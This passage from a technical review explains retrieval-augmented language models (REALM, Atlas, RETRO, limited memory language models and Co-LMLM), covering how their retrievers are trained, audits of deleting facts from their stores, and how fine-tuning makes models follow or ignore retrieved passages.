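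In one example, the hidden word was "Fermat" in a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT, an ordinary model of the same type, gave the word a probability of about one in 10^14. REALM retrieved a passage about constructing a 257-sided polygon, which described 257 as a Fermat prime. REALM gave "Fermat" a probability of 1.0 with that passage and 0.129 averaged over all the retrieved passages.

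Nobody tells the retriever which passages are relevant. If x is the sentence, y the hidden word and z a passage, then each training step changes the passage's score in proportion to

r(z) = [ p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1 ] × p(z | x).

The bracket is positive when the model predicts the word better with the passage than it does on average across the retrieved passages. The retriever therefore learns to prefer passages that help predict the text. Training favors accurate passages only indirectly, to the extent that the training text is accurate.

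Each training step also changes the network that encodes passages, so the stored vectors become outdated. According to *Fine-tune the Entire RAG Architecture (including DPR retriever) for Question-Answering* (2021), refreshing them means running every passage through the new encoder and then rebuilding the index, which could take hours if training paused for both. Guu and colleagues did both on separate processors while training continued, producing a new index about every 500 steps. Between refreshes, they used the old index only to choose candidate passages, then rescored those few with the current weights.

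REALM's index had to be refreshed often. After further training on questions, REALM answered 38.2% of the Natural Questions development set correctly, but only 28.7% when the index was refreshed 30 times less often. An earlier system without this joint training got 31.3%, so joint training with a badly outdated index was worse than skipping it.

REALM also describes a failure at the start of training. An untrained retriever returns passages unrelated to the sentence, so the model learns to ignore retrieved text. The passages then have no effect on its predictions, and the retriever gets no signal to improve. Guu and colleagues avoided this by first training the retriever to match sentences with the documents they came from. They also kept the search from returning the passage the sentence came from, because it contained the hidden word and the retriever would have learned to look for exact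 copies.

Atlas, from Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, applies the same approach to larger models, which generate text, and gives a formula for its cost. For N passages in the store, B training examples per step, K retrieved passages per example and a refresh every R steps, the extra computation is about

N / (100 × B × K × R),

where the 100 reflects a retriever about 25 times smaller than the language model. With 37 million passages, 64 examples, 20 passages each and a refresh every 1,000 steps, this comes to about 30%. Retrieving ten times as many passages as needed and re-scoring them with the current retriever costs about 10%. Another option is to freeze the passage encoder and train only the question encoder, which costs nothing extra because the stored vectors stay valid. For their final models, Izacard and colleagues refreshed the index every 2,500 steps and re-scored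 the top 100 passages.

Their ablations give the clearest evidence that a model must learn to use retrieved text. They trained versions of a model with three billion weights, then gave each one 64 example questions from Natural Questions. The version without retrieval answered 6.5% correctly, and a version with retrieval but no earlier training in using it answered 9.0%. A version trained beforehand with a fixed retriever answered 39.9%. Training the retriever as well raised this to between 40.9% and 45.0%, depending on the method. With 1,024 example questions, the version without earlier retrieval training answered only 9.9%, and training the retriever no longer gave a consistent advantage over leaving it fixed.

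In Atlas, most of the benefit came from teaching the language model, but in REALM the trained retriever mattered more. When Guu and colleagues kept REALM's trained retriever and reset the rest of the model, accuracy fell by less than a point. Resetting the retriever instead lowered it by about three points. Two differences probably explain the contrast. Atlas started from a better retriever, so there was less to gain from training it. REALM had 79,000 questions for its final training, enough to teach the rest of the model to read passages even after a reset.

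The store used during training also needs to suit the training text. When Izacard and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia text but had it retrieve from general web pages, its accuracy with 64 examples was 32.9%, against 42.7% when both were Wikipedia. Both versions used Wikipedia as their store when answering. The first version probably did worse because the web passages were less relevant, so the model learned less from them.

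### RETRO: a retriever that never changes

If the retriever stays fixed, its index can't go stale. *Augmenting Pre-trained Language Models with QA-Memory for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022) first trains the memory's encoder with small memories made from each batch, as TRIME does, then freezes the encoder and builds the full index once. RETRO never trains its retriever. Borgeaud and colleagues used pretrained BERT without further training, so they could find the relevant passages for the whole training set in advance.

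1. BERT turns every chunk of 64 tokens in the database into a single vector. With each vector, the database stores the chunk and the 64 tokens that came after it in the original document.
2. The system cuts a text of 2,048 tokens into 32 chunks and finds the database chunks nearest to each one. During training it uses two of these neighbours per chunk and skips any that come from the same document.
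3. A small encoder with two layers processes each neighbour, together with its continuation, and produces one vector per token. It also takes in the main model's vectors for the chunk that prompted the search, so the same neighbour can receive a different encoding in a different context.
4. The main model processes its text as usual, but every third layer from the sixth onwards has an extra step called chunked cross-attention. Each token's vector h is compared with all the encoded neighbour tokens. A softmax turns the results into weights, and the layer adds the weighted sum of the neighbours' information to h.
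5. The neighbours of one chunk influence only the predictions for the next. Searching with a chunk requires its full text, so using the results to predict that same chunk would give away the answer. The first chunk has no retrieved text to draw on.

With Y for the encoded neighbour tokens, one row per token, and learned matrices K, Q and V, step 4 adds

softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

to the token's vector. Ordinary attention then passes the effect on to later chunks, so a passage retrieved early in a text can still influence its end.

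Indexing chunks rather than single tokens also saves a lot of space. Borgeaud and colleagues calculate that kNN-LM would need 15 terabytes of vectors for a Wikipedia store of four billion tokens, while RETRO's index takes 215 gigabytes. On WikiText-103, with Wikipedia as the store, the two methods performed about equally, with perplexities of 18.97 for RETRO and 19.54 for kNN-LM.

RETRO tolerates a change of memory better than TRIME does. It trained with two neighbours per chunk from 600 billion tokens of text, yet the largest model kept improving with up to 40 neighbours from a database almost three times that size. With retrieval switched off, RETRO performs nearly as well as a model that never had it. Borgeaud and colleagues also added retrieval to a finished model by freezing its weights and training only the new parts, which make up less than a tenth of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter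 version. This took 3% as many training texts as the original training and worked nearly as well as training with retrieval from the start. Because the original weights are frozen, switching retrieval off restores the original model exactly.

### What practice with retrieval adds

Borgeaud and colleagues did not release their models. A team at NVIDIA and several universities rebuilt RETRO and trained it alongside ordinary GPT models on the same 330 billion tokens, with those tokens also serving as the database. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, report these results:

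| RETRO's size | Perplexity, GPT | Perplexity, RETRO | Average accuracy on nine tasks, GPT | Average accuracy, RETRO | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 million | 17.76 | 12.99 | 46.7% | 47.4% | 26% |
| 410 million | 13.18 | 10.06 | 50.0% | 50.4% | 24% |
| 1.5 billion | 10.18 | 8.10 | 54.3% | 55.0% | 12% |

A RETRO with 9.5 billion weights reached a perplexity of 6.72. Its average accuracy was 60.5%, against 60.0% for the matching GPT. The drop in perplexity was large at every size, but the gain in task accuracy was under one point. Retrieval also had little effect on the writing, except that repetition fell by about a fifth on average. Human raters gave the largest models' texts nearly the same fluency scores, 3.83 out of 5 for RETRO and 3.82 for GPT.

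Wang and colleagues also gave GPT retrieved text without first training it to use such text. They put the best match from RETRO's database in front of each question, and accuracy fell to around 24.5%, no better than guessing among four options. They suspect that the retrieved text was noisy and that GPT, without that training, relied on it too heavily. Atlas without such training gained little from its passages, but GPT did far worse with retrieved text than without it.

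A modest amount of training fixes much of this. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT further on Natural Questions with retrieved passages in the prompt, it answered 50.9% correctly. RETRO, which receives passages through its encoder, answered 40.9% correctly after similar training. A variant called RETRO++, which puts the best passage in the prompt and sends the rest through the encoder, reached 54.1%. So even a model built to take in retrieved text through its inner layers did better with the best passage in its prompt. Borgeaud and colleagues had already suspected that RETRO relied too little on its encoder when answering questions.

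Comparing RETRO++ with the GPT that also had passages in its prompt best isolates the value of retrieval in the original training. RETRO++ scored 3.2 points higher after training on the questions, 1.5 points higher in a test without that training, and 1.4 points higher after both models had learned to follow instructions. Training with retrieval from the start helps, but in these experiments a developer could get most of the benefit by briefly training a finished model to read passages.

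### How much of RETRO's gain is copying?

Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that RETRO does more than copy from its database. A large fall in perplexity with little change on tasks could mean that it mainly copies, because text on the web repeats itself and a database of hundreds of billions of tokens often contains part of a test passage word for word. But RETRO still did better than the ordinary model when they restricted the test to chunks that shared no run of more than eight tokens with their nearest matches in the training data.

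Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, trained a RETRO of about 425 million weights on an open dataset of 52 billion tokens. Retrieval lowered its loss (the average negative log probability of the correct token) by 11% overall, by 42% on computer code and by 3% on Wikipedia. They sorted the test tokens by the length of the run of text, ending at each token, that also appeared in the retrieved neighbours. For tokens that appeared in no neighbour, retrieval helped and hurt in roughly equal measure, with a slightly negative net effect. Nearly all of the improvement came from tokens that did appear in a neighbour. When a run of five tokens matched, the loss was 6% of its level for tokens with no match.

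This undermines the eight-token test, because even when a chunk has only short overlaps, its whole gain can come from the few tokens that overlap. But if a retrieved passage names Anthony Burgess and the model correctly writes "Burgess", that token counts as overlapping whether the model lifted a phrase or worked out which of several names answered the question. The result rules out much help with words that the neighbours do not contain, but it can't distinguish blind repetition from sensible use of a fact, except in long runs, where repetition is the natural explanation. Norlund and colleagues also tested only one fairly small model, and they compared it with the same RETRO with retrieval switched off. An operator who wants the model to repeat a corrected fact wants it to copy from the store, but copying is less useful for questions that require combining what the store holds with what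 the weights hold.

### Cost and scale

TRIME adds almost no computation to training, but using a large store slows generation. On one graphics processor, Zhong and colleagues' model handled 3,600 tokens per second with local memory and 300 with the store, which it has to search at every token. The largest model they trained had 247 million weights. RETRO searches once per chunk, or more often if the operator wants fresher matches. RETRO models have grown much larger, and Wang and colleagues mention a successor with 48 billion weights. DeepSeek's Engram trains with its memory at an even larger scale. Its lookup rule is fixed, so it has no index that can become outdated, but its table is part of the weights and has no readable entries to replace.

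Other recent work leaves the model's training alone and measures what a store adds afterwards. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens, without retrieval. They then put five retrieved passages in front of each test question. The retriever was a separate embedding model with eight billion weights, larger than any of the models that used it. Their formula for the reduction in loss is

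C × N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR),

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, R the number of tokens in the store, and the other letters are constants fitted to each benchmark (with N and R in billions and D/N in tens). On seven of nine benchmarks, the fit gave smaller reductions for larger models and for models with more training per weight. The logarithm means that each addition to the store helps less than the one before. In a typical case, a store with one token per weight already gave 91% of the largest gain they measured.

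The formula describes how much more probable the correct answer becomes. For accuracy on multiple-choice questions, the pattern reversed, and the larger, better-trained models gained more. Retrieved text can make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable one, if it also makes the wrong options more probable. Smaller models seem more prone to this.

These results show that, despite the collapse of NVIDIA's GPT, a model that wasn't trained with retrieval can benefit from passages in its prompt, at least when a strong retriever selects them. Singh and colleagues also found that, for their larger models, retrieving text from the model's own training data gave 72–92% of the gain from retrieving new text. Most of the benefit on these benchmarks therefore came from having relevant text in the prompt, even when the model had already trained on it.

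## Training a model to keep facts out of its weights

Deleting an entry from the store of a kNN-LM or a RETRO model often doesn't remove the fact from the system, because the weights hold it as well. A fact is externalised when it is in the store but not in the weights. Deleting its entry then removes the fact from the system, and correcting the entry leaves no older version in the weights.

kNN-LM, TRIME and RETRO don't achieve this, because training adjusts their weights to predict every token of the text, names and dates included. A memory that helps with the prediction may reduce the need to memorise, but nothing in the training prevents it. SILO's removable store does keep whole documents out of training, but the model then can't learn anything else from them either, such as how people write emails.

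A limited memory language model (LMLM) trains on the full text but skips the facts in it. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues introduced the design in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) and changed "Large" to "Limited" in the title of the final version (2026).

### From the Napoleon sentence to a lookup

LMLM stores each fact as a triple of entity, relation and value. The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" yields the triple (Napoleon, Birth Date, August 15, 1769), and the training text becomes:

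Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The brackets stand for special markers. The date now appears twice, first as the value the database returns and then as part of the original sentence.

Zhao and colleagues needed such lookups throughout about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. They first had GPT-4o annotate some 2,000 passages. GPT-4o had access to each full passage, so some of its lookups relied on later text that a model writing from left to right would not have. To filter these out, the researchers briefly trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on annotated text and discarded the tenth of the lookups that it predicted worst. They then trained another copy of Llama on the remaining annotations and used it to annotate the whole corpus. This produced 54.6 million triples about 9.5 million entities.

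The model then trains on next-word prediction as usual, with one change to the loss:

L = − the sum over tokens t of m_t × log p(x_t | the tokens before it),

where m_t is 0 for the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. This is called loss masking. In the Napoleon sentence, training teaches the model to open a lookup after "born on" and to write "Napoleon" and "Birth Date" as the query. It does not teach the model to predict the date that comes back. The second date still counts towards the loss, but by then the same date stands a few tokens earlier, and copying it is much easier than memorising it.

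The finished model generates text until it opens a lookup and completes the query. A program converts the query into a vector and finds the most similar triple, so a query for Napoleon's "Birthday" still finds his "Birth Date". The program inserts the value, and the model continues writing. If no triple reaches a similarity of 0.6, the program inserts the word "unknown", and the model has not been trained how to continue from there.

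The model can also go wrong when the database returns something unsuitable. In a sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the model looked up the year he joined a club. The database returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model wrote "2013". That year came from the weights, whether as a memory or a guess. Someone reading the output with its lookups could at least see that the database had not supplied the year.

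### What a small model gains from the database

Zhao and colleagues trained four models with 124 to 382 million weights. For each one, they also trained an ordinary counterpart on the same text without lookups. Their main test was FactScore, which has a model write biographies and measures the percentage of individual statements that a trusted source supports. The largest LMLM scored 31.9, and its counterpart scored 14.0. Llama 2 7B, with about 18 times as many weights, scored 34.0.

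The comparison with Llama is less impressive than it looks because that model was not trained to follow instructions, so some of its errors may reflect a failure to follow the task rather than missing knowledge. For example, its biography of Itakura described him as the author of *The Artist's Way* and then turned into a review of that book. The LMLM's ordinary counterpart is a fairer comparison. On PopQA questions about rare subjects, the LMLM scored 50.8 and its counterpart 22.7. On T-REx, which tests completion of factual sentences, the scores were 58.1 and 52.0. Both models averaged just under 38% on five tests of general language understanding, but guessing would give about 31%, so those tests could miss a moderate loss of ability.

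Putting passages in the prompt instead gave mixed results. Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-2, with 355 million weights, the four best-matching Wikipedia passages for each question. It scored lower than an LMLM of the same size on FactScore (20.1 against 23.9) and PopQA (37.5 against 52.0), but much higher on T-REx (75.8 against 58.7). T-REx favored GPT-2 because its sentences come word for word from Wikipedia, so the search nearly always finds the missing word. But GPT-2 was also at a disadvantage, since it had not trained on the same text as the LMLM and had no practice using retrieved passages.

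Zhao and colleagues also tested whether leaving some facts in the weights would be better. They ranked the facts by how much a lookup helped to predict them, then trained models with 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or all of the facts in the database. FactScore rose and perplexity fell as the share in the database increased. Only facts that fit into triples can be stored this way, so LMLM still learns other knowledge, such as why Napoleon's Russian campaign failed, in its weights.

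### Co-LMLM: searching with the model's own vector

In July 2026, a team that included some of the same researchers replaced the triples with plain text. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores any short piece of text that states a fact, copied exactly from its source document. To start a lookup, the model produces a marker, and its internal vector at that marker serves as the query, so the model doesn't write one. The program inserts the text of the nearest entry if the similarity is at least 0.7. Otherwise the model continues from its weights.

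The vectors have to be suitable for search, so the model learns to search while it learns to predict. For each fact in the training text, an annotation model writes a question that the fact answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?". Let f be the model's vector at the lookup and q its vector for the matching question. Training then reduces

−log [ exp(f·q/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(f·q_k/τ) over all questions k in the batch ],

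where τ is a constant set to 0.07. This moves the lookup's vector towards its own question and away from the others. A matching term does the same for the question's vector, and the average of the two counts a quarter as much as the next-word loss. As in TRIME, the batch stands in for the full store during training. The next-word loss still masks the facts.

Co-LMLM's Wikipedia store held about 240 million entries, compared with 145 million triples for an improved LMLM that Feldman and colleagues built from the same text. With 360 million weights, Co-LMLM scored 34.2 on FactScore, the improved LMLM 22.9 and an ordinary model 10.0. On PopQA they scored 46.5, 26.6 and 16.2 respectively. Co-LMLM and the improved LMLM both scored 47.4 on T-REx.

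Feldman and colleagues also trained a version on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. It scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, which is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that benchmark measures what models can recall from their weights, and Co-LMLM was looking the answers up. It is more informative to compare it with an ordinary model that trained on the same web pages and received Wikipedia passages in its prompt:

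| Model, 360 million weights | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary, with passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, with passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Passages alone gave the ordinary model most of the improvement on SimpleQA Verified, and with them it did better than Co-LMLM on two of the four tests. Co-LMLM was far ahead on PopQA's rare subjects. Combining Co-LMLM with passages gave the best or nearly best results.

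Most of Co-LMLM's wrong answers come from failed lookups. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA questions, of which it answered 45 incorrectly. In 32 cases it retrieved the wrong text, in 12 it never looked up the relevant fact, and in one it retrieved the answer but failed to give it. When asked who wrote *Rage*, it retrieved and repeated "Bob Woodward", who wrote a book with that title, but not the one the question meant.

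### Forgetting by deleting entries

Removing a fact from ordinary weights takes further training, which tends to damage related knowledge. With an LMLM, the operator deletes the fact's entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, in which a model must forget 5% of the data. A method passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference (p > 0.05) on the forgotten material between the resulting model and one that never trained on it.

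Deleting the entries passed the test without making the model worse at the other questions. Negative preference optimisation, a leading method that trains the model away from the unwanted answers, did make it worse at the other questions. Co-LMLM also passed when Feldman and colleagues repeated the test.

TOFU is an easy case for deletion, however, because Zhao and colleagues built the database from the benchmark's own questions and answers and could identify every entry that held a fact to be forgotten. Their main experiment also started from a Llama model that had already been trained in the ordinary way. They trained it to use lookups and then trained it on the invented authors with masking. The result shows that masking can keep new facts out of the weights during a short period of training, but not that it does the same for the Wikipedia facts in an LMLM's full training.

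### An audit of 12,228 deletions

A single pass mark also can't show how a deleted fact survives, if it does. The weights might still hold it, or another entry might lead the model to the same answer. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separated these possibilities in July 2026. They asked the released 382-million-weight LMLM each question with the database in three states:

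- The database is complete and lookups are on.
- The fact is deleted and lookups are on.
- The fact is deleted and lookups are off.

For each fact, the researchers deleted its own triple and every triple that stated it under other names for the entity, relation or value, then checked that none remained. A correct answer with lookups off counts as recall from the weights. If the model answers correctly after deletion only when lookups are on, the answer must depend on some other entry.

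The researchers used the released database and twelve small ones, four each on countries, politicians and sports. For each subject, the base version held each fact once, and the alias version held it only under alternative names. The noise version added entries that led to the same answer by another route, and the collision version added similar entries with different answers. This gave 2,038 combinations of a fact and a database. The researchers worded each question six ways, for a total of 12,228 deletion tests.

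| Database | Correct before deletion | Still correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Released LMLM database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | about 33% | 13.6% |

The weights alone produced the deleted answer in 0.11% of tests, or about 14 times. Nearly all the other deleted answers that the model still gave came from neighbouring entries. After the researchers deleted the triple (United States, Capital, Washington, D.C.), the search found (Government of United States, Seat of Government, Washington, D.C.), and the model gave the same answer. In the collision version, the search found (United States, Largest City, New York City), and the model named New York City as the capital.

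The wording of the question made little difference to how much survived, with averages between 6.1% and 9.9%. Raeesi and Roed conclude that how complete a deletion is depends more on the database's administrator than on the model.

The averages combine very different results. In the noise version of the countries database, between 23% and 46% of deleted facts survived, depending on the wording. For direct questions, a score based on the words shared with the correct answer fell only from 0.63 to 0.47. The politicians' noise database lowered the average because the model answered almost nothing correctly from it even before deletion. Two of the sports databases had the same problem. Without the politicians' database, about a fifth of answers in the noise version survived.

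But the audit's settings probably raised the figures. When no entry reached the similarity threshold, the program returned the nearest one anyway, whereas Zhao and colleagues' program would have returned "unknown". A stricter threshold might block some of these neighbours, but it would also make lookups fail for some facts that are still in the database. The small databases held 100 to 240 facts each, and Raeesi and Roed designed the noise entries to cause problems. The 0.7% for the released database is closer to ordinary use, but it is based on only 100 facts, with four surviving answers in 600 tests.

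Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting every entry within a certain distance of the target, or storing all the names for a fact as pointers to a single record. The first would delete the entry about the seat of government, but it might also delete the one about the largest city, which nobody asked to remove. The second helps with aliases but doesn't remove a different fact that reveals the answer.

### Does silence show that a fact is absent?

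The audit's 0.11% suggests that the weights contain almost none of the deleted facts. Zhao and colleagues had already measured what their models could do without the database, and their figures look very different:

| Weights | FactScore: ordinary model | LMLM, lookups off | T-REx: ordinary model | LMLM, lookups off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 10.7 | 14.9 | 41.2 | 32.0 |
| 176 million | 10.1 | 11.3 | 46.3 | 34.9 |
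| 355 million | 14.4 | 10.4 | 44.9 | 36.4 |
| 382 million | 14.0 | 12.8 | 52.0 | 38.5 |

On T-REx, the LMLMs kept roughly three quarters to four fifths of the ordinary models' scores without any database. On FactScore, two of them did better than their ordinary counterparts. Feldman and colleagues found a similar pattern. With lookups off, their 360-million-weight model scored 27.4 on T-REx against 46.3 for the ordinary model, but 18.7 on FactScore against 10.0. Scores fall sharply when lookups are turned off, which both groups take as evidence that the facts have moved to the store. The drop shows that the models depend on the store, but the comparison with ordinary models is better evidence of what the weights hold. It suggests that masking reduces the facts in the weights without removing them all.

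Guessing could explain part of the score that remains with lookups off, so a correct answer does not prove that the weights hold the fact. One T-REx item describes Jaideep Sahni as an Indian ____, and a model whose training data never mentioned him could reasonably guess "actor", which is the expected answer. A biography can likewise score points for a nationality that the model inferred from the name.

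A wrong answer doesn't prove that the weights lack the fact. An LMLM is trained to look facts up and copy them, so it gets little practice recalling them. In Raeesi and Roed's illustration of recall from the weights, the lookup returns "unknown" and the model answers anyway. If lookups worked that way throughout the third state, a model that has learned to copy returned values would tend to copy "unknown", whatever its weights contained. The scoring was also strict. For one set of country questions with lookups off, the model's output included on average 18% of the words in the correct answers, yet none of the 100 answers counted as correct. Some of those words could be there by chance, but the 0.11% is probably an underestimate.

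The masking also misses some facts. Feldman and colleagues checked their annotations on parts of 25 Wikipedia articles and found that the annotation model had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. The language model trains on those missed facts as ordinary text. At that rate, several million statements of fact would be left unmasked for a store of 240 million entries. Some of the generated questions also gave away facts, and Feldman and colleagues say this can put those facts into the weights.

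Zhao and colleagues tracked the loss on the returned values while training on the invented TOFU authors. This loss measures how little probability the model assigns to the correct value before seeing it, so it does not depend on the text the model generates. The loss fell quickly under ordinary training but stayed high with masking, even though the model was still learning to predict the repeated copy of each value. This is good evidence that learning to copy a value does not also teach the model to recall it, at least over a few passes through the data.

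A test for Wikipedia facts would need a control, a second LMLM trained the same way on the same text but with every statement of the chosen facts removed. Researchers could then block the lookup markers in both models and compare the probabilities each model gives to the correct answer and to plausible false ones, such as other dates in the 1760s. If the original model favored the correct answer more than the control did, its weights would hold something about the fact, even if the model never stated it. Researchers could also briefly train both models to answer from their weights, using other facts, and then ask about the chosen ones. If the original model then did better than the control, its weights already held the knowledge and it had only lacked training in expressing it.

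If the two models matched on both tests, that would be much stronger evidence that the facts are absent from the weights than a model's failure to state them, though a more sensitive method might still find a trace. The TOFU comparison includes such a control, but it covers fictional authors and doesn't try to train recall back. Raeesi and Roed had no control model. Building one at this scale would take fairly little compute, since each of Zhao and colleagues' models took the equivalent of at most eight days on a single H100 GPU.

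## Controllability: changing the output by changing the memory

When an operator corrects an entry, the model should start giving the new answer. This requires the retriever to find the corrected entry and the model to follow it even if its weights support the old answer. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) studied the second step in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*. They gave two families of Google models, T5 and PaLM, a question together with one passage and checked whether the answer came from the passage.

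### Following relevant text and ignoring the rest

Controllability is how reliably the output changes to match a relevant entry, even when the weights say otherwise. Robustness to irrelevant text is how reliably the model ignores retrieved text that does not answer the question. Li and colleagues want a model to have both, so they rank the possible sources of an answer:

relevant context > the model's weights > irrelevant context.

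The context is the passage in the prompt. It is relevant only if it logically implies an answer to the question. A passage about the right person or topic that leaves the question open is irrelevant, and retrievers often return such passages. Let M be the original model, M′ the model after the training that Li and colleagues propose, q the question, c the passage and a the answer that c supports. The aim is then

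- M′(c + q) = a if c is relevant,
- M′(c + q) = M(q) if c is irrelevant.

Nobody tells the model which case applies, so it has to work this out from the passage and the question.

A controllable model should give the answer in the passage even when that answer is false. One test question was which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, with a passage edited to name the Rolling Stones. A T5 model trained with Li and colleagues' method answered "The Rolling Stones", while a T5 model with ordinary training answered "Pink Floyd". Another question was how British art has survived in Normandy, but the passage was about Norman art in Britain, which survives mainly as stonework and metalwork. The ordinary model answered "stonework or metalwork", while Li and colleagues' model answered "In museums" and labelled the passage irrelevant.

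A model can have either property without the other. One that ignores every passage is perfectly robust, but no entry can change its answers, while one that copies an answer from every passage is easy to control but has no robustness. Li and colleagues' experiments produced milder versions of both extremes. Training only on relevant passages made models more controllable than ordinary training did, but it damaged robustness more than any other method they tried, because the training data included no passages to ignore. When they left edited passages like the Rolling Stones one out of their own training data, controllability fell sharply and robustness rose slightly.

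### Replacing the whole store

Lewis and colleagues tested the retriever and the model together by replacing the entire store. They listed 82 political offices whose holder changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They then asked their system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", using a copy of Wikipedia from each date as the store.

| Store | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader |
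|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The language model's weights were the same throughout. The 12% may be higher than the 4% because an article from 2018 often still mentions the previous leader, while an article from 2016 can rarely name the next one.

Izacard and colleagues ran a similar test on Atlas with 806 questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020. The footballer Theo Walcott, for example, played for Arsenal in 2017 and Everton in 2020. They trained an 11-billion-weight Atlas on 248 other questions of this kind, using the answers from one of the two years, then tested it with a Wikipedia store from each year.

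| Answers used in training | Store when tested | Gave the 2017 answer | Gave the 2020 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7% | 1.5% |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1% | 4.2% |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5% | 60.5% |

The swap worked in both directions, though the swapped models scored seven or eight points lower than models trained on answers from the same year as the store. With the 2020 store, the model trained on 2017 answers still gave the 2017 answer to 10.2% of the questions, compared with 3.5% for the model trained on 2020 answers. Both models used the same store, so the difference must come from the training.

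Both experiments are fairly easy tests of controllability. Replacing all of Wikipedia updates every article that mentions a fact, so few passages are left to contradict the new answer. The weights also interfered little in the Atlas test. A T5 model of the same size, trained on the 2017 answers but without a store, got only 12.1% of them right. Correcting a single famous fact is harder, because the weights then strongly favor the old answer.

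### Knowledge-aware fine-tuning, step by step

Li and colleagues designed knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT) for such conflicts. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. One of their examples pairs the question "In which country did Warsaw Pact officials meet to dissolve the alliance?" with a passage saying that ministers met in Hungary on 25 February 1991.

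1. Li and colleagues collect questions and passages from four public datasets and try to keep only passages that really imply the answer.
2. They ask the original model each question without a passage and record its answer. The prompt encourages the model to decline when it doesn't know.
3. They give a T5 model some examples of real answers paired with plausible fake ones, and it suggests "Russia" as a fake answer to the Warsaw Pact question. A program then replaces every "Hungary" in the passage with "Russia". This is the counterfactual context.
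4. They add irrelevant passages. Some are random passages about other subjects. Others are on the same topic as the question but don't answer it, and these are harder to recognise as irrelevant.
5. They train the model to give the target answer for each type of context, along with a label for the type.

| Context type | What the passage says | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The ministers met in Hungary | Hungary (from context) |
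| Counterfactual | The ministers met in Russia | Russia (from context) |
| Irrelevant | Nothing about where they met | The model's own earlier answer (irrelevant context) |
| Empty | No passage | The model's own earlier answer (empty context) |

For an irrelevant passage, KAFT's target is the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong. Most question-answering datasets use the true answer whatever the passage says, which Li and colleagues call noisy fine-tuning. If the target is "Hungary" and the passage never says where the ministers met, the model can get the answer right only by disregarding the passage. Enough examples like that teach it to disregard passages in general. The drawback of KAFT's targets is that Li and colleagues had to build a separate training set for each model, because models' own answers differ.

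Training on false passages could also teach the models falsehoods. To check, Li and colleagues asked the trained models the same questions without passages. The models gave the fake answers 0.7% to 7.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% to 6.6% before training, so they had learned to follow the passages without memorising them.

### Measuring the two properties

To measure controllability, Li and colleagues used questions that all five of their original models could answer without help, so the weights already held the right answer. They supplied a passage edited to give a fake answer and counted a success if the output contained more than 80% of the words in the fake answer, ignoring common words such as "the".

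The robustness test used questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which human annotators marked some questions as unanswerable from the passage. The model succeeded if fewer than half the words in its answer appeared in the passage.

The robustness measure checks only that the model did not copy from the passage. "In museums" passes, but so would any invented answer whose words aren't in the passage. The controllability measure tests only edits in which a program swaps one name for another, and KAFT trains on edits made in the same way. Li and colleagues kept the examples they used to generate fake answers separate between training and testing. But an operator can't use the score to predict how the model would respond to a correction written as a new article or a short note.

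### Larger models ignored the passage more

The five models ranged from T5 XL, with 3 billion weights, to PaLM 540B. The larger ones answered more questions correctly but followed edited passages less often, both before fine-tuning and after standard kinds of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues point out that a larger model holds more facts in its weights, so more of its answers compete with the passage.

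After KAFT, PaLM 540B was 24 times as controllable as after noisy fine-tuning, with similar accuracy on unedited passages. Controllability can't exceed 100%, so the noisily fine-tuned model must have followed at most about 4% of the edited passages. An operator trying to correct well-known facts through that model's prompt would nearly always have failed. KAFT also made PaLM 540B six times as robust as noisy fine-tuning did, and 1.6 times as robust as the original model.

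Most of the gain in controllability came from the edited passages, but cleaner training data helped without them. Li and colleagues trained two models on four versions of the data, none with edited passages. In this table, the data become cleaner from top to bottom:

| Training data | Controllability, PaLM 62B | Controllability, T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| True answer as the target, whatever the passage | 15% | 37% |
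| KAFT targets; a passage counts as relevant if it contains the answer | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT targets; stricter check that the passage implies the answer | 33% | 54% |
| The same, without the TriviaQA dataset | 52% | 69% |

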